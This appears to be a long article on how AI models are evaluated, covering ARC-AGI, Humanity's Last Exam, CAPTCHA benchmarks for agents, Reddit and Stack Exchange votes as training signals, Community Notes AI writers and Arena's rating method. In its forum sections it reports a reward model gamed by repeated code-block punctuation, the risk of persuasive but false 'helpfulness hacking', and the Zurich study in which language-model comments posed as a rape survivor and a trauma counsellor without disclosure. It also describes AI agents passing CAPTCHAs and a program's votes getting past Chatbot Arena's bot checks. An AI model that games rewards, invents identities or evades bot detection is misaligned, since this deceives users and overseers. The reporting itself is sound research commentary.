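The case for the adapters is much like the Hawking example. A person playing the games remembers earlier reasoning, and a model that loses it is at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning new rules. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so its score is better for comparing models. The adapter score is better for finding out what a model can do in a product that preserves its reasoning.

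However we count, models went from almost no marks to most of the available marks in nine months, on games with a hidden test set. Memorised answers do not easily explain this. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it aims to launch in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from difficult questions in many academic fields, keeping only those that leading models had failed. The best model scored 8% in the January 2025 paper that introduced the exam (Phan et al.). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

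The rise is real progress, but the starting score was low by design. Models in early 2025 could answer far more than 8% of expert questions in general, but the makers had removed the questions that models got right. Some of the remaining failures were also due to chance. If a model has a 20% chance of getting each question right, one round of screening removes about a fifth of the questions, and the same model would then get about 20% of the rest right on a second attempt. Tool use also makes the two scores hard to compare, especially if the tools include web search.

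Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. Screening leaves 190 of those 950 and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Expert reviewers can catch some of these, but they have to check the hardest questions in the pool.

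The makers have since refined Humanity's Last Exam into HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the new version in October 2026, which already leaves limited room for higher scores. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo predicted that any test whose makers choose questions because machines fail them would be replaced in this way. The exam also has no norm group, so a score of 74.2% can't be converted into a rank among people. Its questions cover so many specialities that no single person could be expected to do well.

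### Private question sets

Test makers increasingly keep their questions secret to avoid contamination. How well this works depends on where the model runs. An entry in the ARC-AGI-2 contest runs without internet access on computers the organisers control, so the questions stay there. Testing a company's own model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, as Tracking AI does with its offline puzzles. ARC Prize therefore tests such models on a separate set that it calls semi-private.

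When test questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes or judge whether they measure what the makers intend, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. Repeated attempts also reveal a little about the hidden questions, even if the entrant sees only a total score. The two ARC contests of 2026 received 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, or about 12 per team, according to Faisal. A team's best score is therefore partly luck, so the contests rank teams on a private leaderboard, separate from the public one.

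Test makers can use a program to generate new questions for each test, as Haznitrama and colleagues did for their written matrix puzzles. Memorising old answers then doesn't help, and anyone can inspect the program. But a developer can run the same program to produce unlimited practice material, so new questions protect against memorised answers much better than against training for the format.

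## CAPTCHAs as a pass-or-fail signal

A CAPTCHA is a test that checks whether a visitor to a website is a person. A program generates new questions for each test. The visitor might have to type some distorted letters or click every photograph that contains a bus, and the site grants or denies access based on the response. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

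### The inventors' argument

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) sets two conditions for a CAPTCHA. At least a share α of people must pass it with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must give researchers a solution to a problem they agree is hard. The makers must also publish the code, so that only the random numbers behind each puzzle stay secret. A test that relied on a hidden list of questions, as many AI benchmarks now do, would not count.

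Because of the second condition, the inventors thought a CAPTCHA would be useful whether or not a program could pass it. Websites can use it to tell people from programs until a program passes, which would mean somebody has solved an AI problem, preferably a useful one. The inventors hoped this would lead security researchers, and even malicious programmers, to advance AI. If programs learned to solve one kind of puzzle, a site could switch to another, because a CAPTCHA only has to keep programs out at the moment someone uses it.

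By 2014 automated tools could read distorted-text CAPTCHAs with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). It is less clear how much breaking each one advanced AI. A program that passes one site's test advances the field only if the test represents a wider problem, and commercial CAPTCHAs, whose code is private, come with no proof that they do. A successful program can be narrow, as the 960-line program that did well on IQ tests shows.

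### How reCAPTCHA turned answers into labels

By 2008, people were spending hundreds of thousands of hours a day on CAPTCHAs. That year, *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, described a way to use this effort to transcribe scanned books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs read the scans, and website visitors were given the words that the programs read differently or that were not in a dictionary.

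Each visitor saw a control word with a known spelling and a second word with an unknown one. A visitor who typed the control word correctly was probably a person making an effort, so the system recorded their other answer as a vote. Each human answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote, and a spelling needed 2.5 votes to win. If one program had read a word as "morning" and the other as "moming", two visitors who typed "morning" would settle it, with 2 + 0.5 votes. If neither program had read the word correctly, it needed a third visitor. When the first three visitors agreed with each other and with neither program, the word became a control word for other people.

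On 24,080 words from the archive of the *New York Times*, this method got 99.1% right, against 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program. It made 216 errors, and the professional transcribers who prepared the comparison text originally made 189. In the method's first year, people solved 1.2 billion of these puzzles and deciphered 440 million words. At about 13 seconds per puzzle, each word took about 35 seconds of human time, much slower than a typist. But visitors had to solve a CAPTCHA anyway, and the two-word version took them no longer than an ordinary one.

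A scanned word with an agreed spelling can also be used to train a text-recognition program, so visitors' answers could help make the test obsolete. According to the 2008 paper, control words resembled about 4% of the words in scanned books, so a program that could read half of the control words would improve text recognition on those books by about two percentage points.

The team suggested labelling pictures in a similar way, and reCAPTCHA later used photographs. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on puzzles, some of which used a public set of reCAPTCHA pictures.

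### What a single pass or fail hides

A CAPTCHA is as quick and cheap for a developer to use as any other automatic check. The developer gives the puzzle to an agent, a language model connected to software that lets it view a page, click and type. The pass rate over many puzzles is a reasonable summary of whether the agent can complete the whole task.

A pass-or-fail result on a CAPTCHA does not show which step failed. An agent that gets each of four steps right 90% of the time passes about two-thirds of puzzles, and so does an agent that is perfect at three steps and fails the fourth a third of the time. The pass rate alone therefore does not show whether an agent needs to improve at every step or only one.

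*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent using OpenAI's o3 scored zero on puzzles for different reasons. On one puzzle, it had a sensible plan but clicked in the wrong place. On another, it understood that it had to slide a piece into a gap but could not line the piece up. On a third, it relied on file names and page text instead of the pictures and chose wrongly.

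The small open model Qwen3.5-9B is a more extreme case. It passed 11.4% of the puzzles that Zhang and colleagues gave it, a score that could be mistaken for a sign of poor vision. It averaged 56.6% on the four of 20 puzzle types that submit the answer automatically, but got at most 0.5% on each of the other 16, mainly because it seldom pressed the submit button.

Pass or fail is also a limited training reward, because a model learns nothing from a puzzle if all its attempts fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a reward that was higher for submitting an answer and for coming closer to the right one. Training on the outcome alone also leaves the model's reasoning unsupervised, so *CaptchaMind* (2026) describes 16,000 puzzles that include notes on the relevant parts of the picture and the steps of the solution.

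### Behaviour and browser history

Many CAPTCHAs now check visitors' behaviour as well as their answers. Searles and colleagues inspected 200 popular websites and found Google's reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. It required a click, analysed the visitor's behaviour and only sometimes added a picture puzzle. Sliding puzzles, on 14 sites, checked timing as well as accuracy. Another 12 sites had references to a CAPTCHA in their code but displayed none. The researchers used private browsing windows because cookies from earlier visits can change what a site does. A pass may therefore mean only that the browser and its user looked ordinary.

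Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested agents on two versions of their own CAPTCHA pages, one that required only a right answer and another that also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags fitted the task. The table gives average pass rates for both versions on the same eight families of puzzles.

| Model | Right answer is enough | Behaviour must also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
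| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first place to third, and its score on a puzzle about restoring scrambled tiles falls from 96.5% to zero. A developer who saw only the second set of scores might spend months improving the model's vision.

These results date from June 2026, and newer agents do better. In October, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* that GPT-5.5 passed 80.0% of behaviour-checked tasks with the best of four sets of control software, or harnesses. With the other three it passed 66.7%, 43.3% and 26.7%. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, the score depends on the harness as well as the model. With the harness that scored 66.7%, the page rejected correct answers on 13 of 90 tasks, which would be more than a third of the failures.

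### How people and models compare

Before the current generation of models, Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people recruited online solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. Average solving times ranged from 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, depending on the type of CAPTCHA. People solved 50% to 84% of distorted-text puzzles correctly, while programs in earlier papers had passed the various types 85% to 100% of the time. The human and machine figures come from different experiments and are only roughly comparable, but a test that stops more people than programs no longer serves its purpose. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 real users of reCAPTCHA v2, concluded that websites should stop using it.

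General-purpose models started from a much lower level than those specialised programs. Luo and colleagues built 225 puzzles of 20 types and tested nine models in the same browser software. Zhang and colleagues made 4,000 test puzzles of the same 20 types and tested three commercial models. The newest of these experiments, *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), introduced a CAPTCHA based on pictures in which people tend to see a hidden word or animal. Each puzzle shows nine pictures, and the solver has to select every one that contains the target and no others.

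| Date | Test puzzles | People | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 225 | 93.3% | 5.0% to 40.0% |
| September 2026 | 4,000 | 94.1% | 49.4% to 69.2% |
| November 2026 | 16 | 66.1% | 20.8% on average |

The 40% in the first row is o3's score. Each agent attempted every puzzle type once, and nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 puzzles. If the team calculated the scores from 20 puzzles, o3's has a standard error of about 11 points. Software also affects the scores. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reports 46.8% on the 225 puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 25.0% in the original test.

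Training on such puzzles greatly improves scores. Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 11.4% to 70.5% with worked examples, and then to 71.7% with reinforcement learning, slightly above the best commercial model they tested. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports a rise from 39.3% to 84.2% for a larger open model on a different set of puzzles.

The November result gives website owners only weak evidence that the CAPTCHA can separate people from models. Seven people attempted the 16 puzzles and got 74 of 112 attempts right, while three models got 10 of 48. The models included GPT-5.5 but none of the leading models of late 2026. However, newer models were not reliably better at this kind of picture. On the larger benchmark behind the CAPTCHA, GPT-5.5 averaged 15.6% and the older GPT-5.1 averaged 22.3%.

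A site also needs programs to pass far less often than 20.8% of the time. Under the convention von Ahn and colleagues described in 2008, a program should pass at most once in 10,000 attempts, and a CAPTCHA that a program passes 5% of the time is already broken. On an examination, 5% would be a very poor score.

Repeating the puzzle can widen the gap between people and agents, as the inventors pointed out. Suppose a site sets five puzzles and requires four right answers, and each attempt succeeds independently. At the 2025 rates of 93.3% for people and 40.0% for agents, about 96% of people and 9% of agents would get through. At the September 2026 rates of 94.1% and 69.2%, about 97% of people and 51% of agents would get through. The site could add more puzzles, but that would try visitors' patience. In one part of their study, Searles and colleagues found that between 18% and 45% of participants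 gave up after seeing the first CAPTCHA.

### Live sites and offline copies

Real websites would be a poor source of feedback for a developer, even though they supply fresh tests for free. A service can change its puzzles without notice, so a falling pass rate might reflect a new puzzle rather than a worse model. Even Searles and colleagues, who set up reCAPTCHA on their own study pages, could not control whether a participant got a picture puzzle after clicking the checkbox.

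Developers also need far more attempts than a live site will allow. Zhang and colleagues ran their trained model five times on each of 4,000 puzzles, or 20,000 attempts for one evaluation. CAPTCHAs exist to stop this sort of traffic, and sites that use them commonly forbid automated access in their terms. Zhang and colleagues ran everything on pages they hosted themselves.

Offline puzzles stay the same from one version of a model to the next, and the developer can record every step, but nobody changes the puzzles when models learn to pass. Luo and colleagues could not collect commercial puzzles, which are proprietary, so they had designers and an image generator make imitations. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 71.7% on test puzzles from the same source as its training puzzles, 51.0% on Open CaptchaWorld and 20.0% on Halligan, which is based on puzzle types that real websites use. The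 three sets may differ in difficulty, but we would expect this drop if much of the gain was specific to the training puzzles. The offline setting also leaves out the mouse movements that some sites analyse, because the model's discrete clicks and drags cannot reproduce them.

### Keeping programs out of polls

One of the inventors' first examples of the need for CAPTCHAs was an online poll. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked which American university had the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with a program of their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032. Every other university had fewer than 1,000. Von Ahn and colleagues concluded that nobody could trust such a poll unless only people could vote.

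The same problem affects sites where visitors vote on language models. Chatbot Arena, which asks visitors to choose between two models' answers, has used Cloudflare's bot detection and reCAPTCHA v3. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, reported that votes cast by their own program in October 2024 still got past these checks. They sent 100 prompts and voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the ranking with false votes.

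A CAPTCHA protects a poll by forcing a program to make many attempts for each false vote. A program that passes once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts per vote. At a pass rate of 20.8% it needs about five, and at 69.2% fewer than two. As pass rates rise, a site must rely more on other evidence that its voters are separate people, such as verified accounts. Chatbot Arena also limits the number of votes from each internet address and compares a user's votes with past patterns.

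A CAPTCHA doesn't stop a real person from voting carelessly, since a visitor who clicks at random passes it as easily as one who reads both answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices in writing. That might discourage careless voters, but a language model could write the explanations.

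## Forum votes as training data and as a live test

Forum votes are a free record of what readers like. On Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic forums called subreddits, members vote posts and comments up or down, and those with high scores appear nearer the top of the page. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers, the person who asked a question can also mark one answer as accepted. Language model developers have used these votes to filter pretraining text, make preference pairs and score answers.

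### Filtering web pages by karma

When OpenAI built GPT-2, large collections of web pages contained a lot of unintelligible text, and sorting them by hand would have cost too much. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, used Reddit votes as a filter instead. They collected only pages linked on Reddit with at least 3 karma, the points Reddit gives for votes. The 45 million links produced WebText, which contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, after cleaning.

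Three points is a low threshold, since a new post starts with one. Radford and colleagues took it as a sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or just funny. GPT-2 beat the previous best results on seven of eight language-modelling tests. But Radford's team, unlike the Olmo team, did not run a control by training the same model on unfiltered pages, so the result does not show how much the votes helped.

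### Turning votes into preference pairs

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each pair contains two replies to the same post. The higher-scoring reply counts as better, but the dataset includes the pair only if that reply was not posted before the other.

If a comment from 9 a.m. has 40 points and one from noon has 25, the earlier comment may be better, or more people may have seen it, so the dataset leaves the pair out. If the noon comment has 40 points and the earlier one has 25, the dataset includes the pair, because the noon comment scored higher despite starting later. This rule removes the advantage of being early, but it also discards many pairs in which the earlier comment was better. Exposure can still be unequal, because a late comment that quickly collects a few votes can move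 up the page and attract more readers.

Stack Exchange answers need a different treatment because of the accepted answer. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if accepted

An answer with negative votes gets −1. StackLLaMA, a demonstration model from 2023 that Beeching, Belkada and colleagues describe in *Llama-se-rl-peft*, used the same scoring. Here is how it would work for a question with four answers:

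| Answer | Votes | Accepted | log₂(1 + votes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | no | 4.95 | 5 |
| B | 12 | yes | 3.70 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| C | 5 | no | 2.58 | 3 |
| D | −2 | no | – | −1 |

Answers A and B tie, so they cannot form a pair. The other five combinations can, because A and B each beat C and D, and C beats D. Askell and colleagues sampled two answers with different scores from each question, which gave them 5.8 million training pairs. *StackLlama* reports using up to ten pairs per question.

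Acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its votes, which adds roughly one point. Rounding removes many pairs whose vote counts are too close to mean much, such as 30 against 25, but it does so unevenly. An answer with 22 votes scores 5 and one with 21 scores 4, so a single vote can create a pair. The formula also does not account for when people posted their answers, and neither do the 1.1 million Reddit pairs that Askell and colleagues made from raw upvotes.

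Noisy pairs can still be useful in large numbers. Askell and colleagues first trained models to recognise the better text in pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia's edit history, then trained them further on small sets of other judgements, such as people's preferences between summaries. The first stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters when the second stage used 500 pairs, but it helped less when the second stage used 5,000. About 70% of the first-stage data came from Stack Exchange, so most of it was based on votes. The votes add little on tasks where better judgements are plentiful.

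### What moves a vote besides quality

A model trained on the Stanford pairs picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on individual subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%. The remaining error comes partly from the model and partly from the votes, which depend on more than a comment's quality.

One pair in the dataset comes from a cooking forum, where someone asked how to break ten pounds of raspberries down to the seeds. One reply suggested an enzyme. The other explained that raspberry stains fade and hoped that a woman would get nice photos of the stains on her dress. The second reply doesn't answer the question, but it must have had at least one upvote, because the dataset excludes replies without one. Readers upvote jokes, stories and pleasant asides, and the score doesn't distinguish those votes from votes for useful advice.

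Votes also depend on which comments people see. When Glenski and Weninger ran the experiment reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default. Popular posts often drew thousands, so many comments had almost no chance of a vote. Votes also reflect who is in the forum. Where most members share an opinion, even a well-argued comment that disputes it can lose votes. The Stanford dataset's creators warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. They also warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

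Readers can also see how others have voted. A high score might attract further upvotes, or the comment might be good enough that it would have earned them anyway. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that only a randomised experiment can separate the two explanations. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran one on a news site similar to Reddit.

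The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. Of these, 4,049 received an artificial upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 received an artificial downvote and the other 95,290 received neither, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. Users then cast 308,515 votes. After an artificial upvote, the next vote was 32% more likely to be positive, and the comment's final score was 25% higher on average. *Views you can use?* (Dizikes, 2013) reports that these comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score. After an artificial downvote, some readers also voted the comment down and others voted it back up, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. Upvotes attracted more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

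Comments in this experiment averaged only about three votes each, so one extra vote made up much of the score the next reader saw. Glenski and Weninger cast random votes on Reddit, where scores also determine position. Among 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an upvote did not reliably raise the average score, but a downvote lowered it by 37%. The comment result is weaker evidence because the program should have assigned comments equally to the three groups, yet 35,704 received an upvote and 28,952 received no vote, a gap far too large to be chance. Comments may have dropped out of some groups more than others.

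A 25% rise in votes can create a false preference. Two equally good answers that would each have earned 20 votes both score 4 on the Stack Exchange formula. If an early upvote raises one to 25 votes, it scores 5 and is treated as the better answer. The Stanford dataset team suggests training only on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score, which would exclude this case. On the cooking forum, training on this smaller set, with at most five pairs from each post, produced a more accurate model. Blind side-by-side comparisons prevent herding by hiding earlier votes.

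Training can then magnify whatever else voters happened to favour. Stack Exchange answers with blocks of code usually rank higher than answers without them, and StackLLaMA's reward model learned this pattern. In some training runs, the language model's reward suddenly rose because its answers were mostly repeats of the punctuation that marks the start of a code block.

### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

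Community Notes, a system on the social network X, tries to remove the effect of group opinion from its ratings. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0, as *Community Notes by X* explains. An algorithm then looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula for the rating that user u gives note n:

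rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generously this user rates, and fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. The product of fᵤ and fₙ is positive if the viewpoints match and negative if they clash. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, accounts for what remains. The algorithm infers the viewpoints from the pattern of ratings and uses them to explain as much of the ratings as it can, so a note gets a high iₙ only if its appeal does not depend on viewpoint.

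Suppose μ is 0.4, all users are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and 90 of a note's 100 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1:

| Note | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Plain average | Viewpoint fₙ | Helpfulness iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second note has the higher plain average because its supporters outnumber its opponents. The first scores much higher on helpfulness. The real algorithm also penalises notes with few ratings.

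An organised group can still interfere with the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that gained helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The person whose post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it as unhelpful, and after about a day it lost that status. Other raters may also have affected the result, but the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty more such appeals from this channel and another.

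### Training note writers on the ratings

Li and colleagues proposed in June 2025 that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. The models would be trained on those ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note, and the system would combine those predictions into an expected iₙ, which would be the reward.

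They foresaw several problems. A model might learn to write false but persuasive notes with impressive sources, which they call helpfulness hacking. It might settle on one bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. Too many notes might also exhaust the people who rate them.

The severity of the first risk depends on how closely helpfulness follows accuracy. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier check of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. That is reassuring about notes from people who were mostly trying to be right, but it is much weaker evidence about notes from a model trained to earn high ratings, because Goodhart's law applies once the rating is the target.

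X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025. A year later, people and AI together were producing 86% more helpful notes per day. X's own Community Writer is the largest AI writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people.

One of the two models that write its drafts is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. Each model writes up to three drafts per post, and a small model trained on past ratings picks the best. Further filters reject weak drafts, and another model monitors incoming ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail. The 52% therefore measures the whole system, not the effect of training on the ratings. Choosing the best of three drafts is also much weaker optimization than reinforcement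 learning.

An outside test better shows how one AI writer compares with individual people. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that 13.07% of the AI writer's notes reached helpful status, a higher rate than 84.7% of human writers achieved, and higher than 78.4% of those with at least 30 notes. About 1% of its notes were given unhelpful status. The AI notes tended to arrive later and get fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises, so the figures may understate their quality.

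Preference pairs can also come from other signs of group approval, such as citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses pairs built from citations to teach a model which research is promising. Citations share some of the faults of forum votes, since older and better-known papers have had more chances to collect them.

### Posting a model's output to see how it does

Developers can also use votes as a live test by posting a model's output and seeing how people vote on it. Community Notes now openly allows this. A new AI writer first submits notes that no volunteer sees. Automatic checks test its latest 50 notes for working links, abuse and opinionated wording, and only a writer that passes can collect human ratings. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish notes.

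X then sets each AI writer's daily note limit by its hit rate, which is roughly the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, a difference of 1.4 points. Developers get new posts every day and ratings from people with varied opinions. The raters see a label saying that AI wrote the note, so the test is not blind. X also forbids developers from using its content to train a foundation model, which limits what outsiders can do with the results.

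Ordinary forums have no such arrangement, and researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment without one on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". A delta is a more specific signal than an upvote because it comes from the person the comment addressed.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some were written from a generic prompt. Others were personalised using a model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier writing. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In the researchers' draft paper, the personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the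 trained model 9%, against about 3% for human comments.

The comparison with human commenters is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not assign posts at random to human and AI commenters, and many human comments are quick replies that don't try to change anyone's mind. Some AI comments also had an unfair advantage because they claimed experiences that no model has had. One account posed as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. Invented life stories can be very convincing, which helps a comment earn a delta.

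Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment or had agreed to it, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review of such studies, but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks small. After the public reaction, the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

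Even with consent, a live forum would be a slow way to choose between similar models. A developer would need about 23,000 comments from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 18% and 17% at the usual 95% confidence level. Glenski and Weninger waited four days before recording final scores. Those scores were extremely uneven, so a few very popular posts could determine which model had the higher average.

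### Fewer people and more AI text

Forums became useful to model developers because people were already asking and answering each other's questions there. Many now ask a language model instead. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. A general loss of interest in forums is therefore an unlikely explanation for the fall.

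Stack Overflow received about 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014. By the beginning of 2026, the site's public data showed fewer than 5,000. The old answers are still available, but models have already trained on them, and those answers do not cover newer software. Because the site now has few readers, a new answer may never collect enough votes to form a reliable pair.

The votes that remain also become harder to interpret. If a language model wrote both answers in a pair, a new model can't learn from them what a knowledgeable person would write. The vote can still show which answer a reader preferred, unless a program cast it. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, but moderators cannot reliably recognise them. Older collections avoid most of this problem. WebText stops in December 2017, and the Stanford dataset uses only posts from before 2023.

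Community Notes allows AI writers, and it is now short of ratings rather than notes. A note needs about ten volunteer ratings to reach helpful status, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. The Community Writer can easily draft more notes, but volunteers still have to rate them.

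## Blind side-by-side votes and how they become a ranking

In a blind side-by-side comparison, the voter sees two answers to the same prompt at the same time, without knowing which models wrote them or what other people chose. This avoids two problems with forum scores, which depend partly on when a post appeared and how earlier readers voted.

The best-known site for such comparisons is Arena. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later known as LMArena. According to Arena, by June 2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

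### From a prompt to a vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a comparison works. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, say both are bad, or continue the conversation until one model seems better. The site reveals the names only after the vote. It discards the vote if a model's name or its maker's name comes up in the conversation, because the voter may have known which model was answering.

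Visitors supply the prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions that could leak into training data. Nobody has to write an answer key or a rubric, but without one, nobody checks whether the voter can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Most votes in the early data were about short exchanges. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site recorded about 243,000 conversations from 90,000 users. The average prompt was 95 tokens long and the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns.

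### From votes to ratings

Arena at first used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. An Elo rating changes after every game, so the result depends on the order of the games. Arena now fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, and their order makes no difference. It kept the look of chess ratings by stretching the scale, so that a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

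P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of comparisons, a lead of 100 points 64%, and a lead of 400 points 91%. The formula is the same as before but in different units, so a difference of 1 on the original Bradley–Terry scale is about 174 points here.

The ratings also allow comparisons between models that were never compared directly. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 60 of 100 with C. Each result implies a lead of about 70.4 points, so A should be about 141 points ahead of C and beat it 69% of the time. If A and C are also compared and the results differ from that prediction, the program looks for the ratings that make the whole set of votes most likely.

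Only differences between ratings matter, so Arena fixed the scale by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114. It also counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, so the "win rate" in the formula includes half of the ties. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe both details in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

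Each rating comes with a 95% confidence interval. Chiang and colleagues calculate it by a method that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula does not describe voters exactly. They then rank each model by counting the rivals that are clearly better:

rank = 1 + the number of models whose lowest plausible rating is above this model's highest plausible rating

### Which models meet

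Chiang and colleagues favour pairs of models whose win rate is still uncertain, usually because the models are similar in strength or have met few times, since pairing models at random would waste many votes. If two evenly matched models have met 100 times, the standard error of their win rate is 5 percentage points, and one more vote reduces it by about 0.025 points. After 10,000 meetings, one more vote reduces it by about a thousandth as much.

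In later rules, LMArena also considered what visitors would enjoy. An earlier version of its *Leaderboard Policy* gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes. After release, the weight fell to 1, or to 3 if the model was in the top ten. A model with 3,000 votes could be retired if its maker had released two newer ones in the same series, or if more than three other companies offered better models at the same or a lower price. Arena (2026) now normally gives public models an equal chance of appearing, but still favors new and leading ones.

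Uneven sampling doesn't have to bias the ratings. If one pair of models appears twice as often as another, each of its votes can count half as much. A model that rarely appears still has a wider confidence interval, because weighting doesn't add information.

### The ranking for 16–22 November 2026

The Chinese technology site IT之家 published Arena's tables for this week. The table below covers general text conversations. Its last two columns show the results of applying the win-rate formula and the ranking rule to the published figures.

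| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | First place's expected win rate | Rank by confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | – | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52% | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52% | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53% | 3 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 | 53% | 3 |
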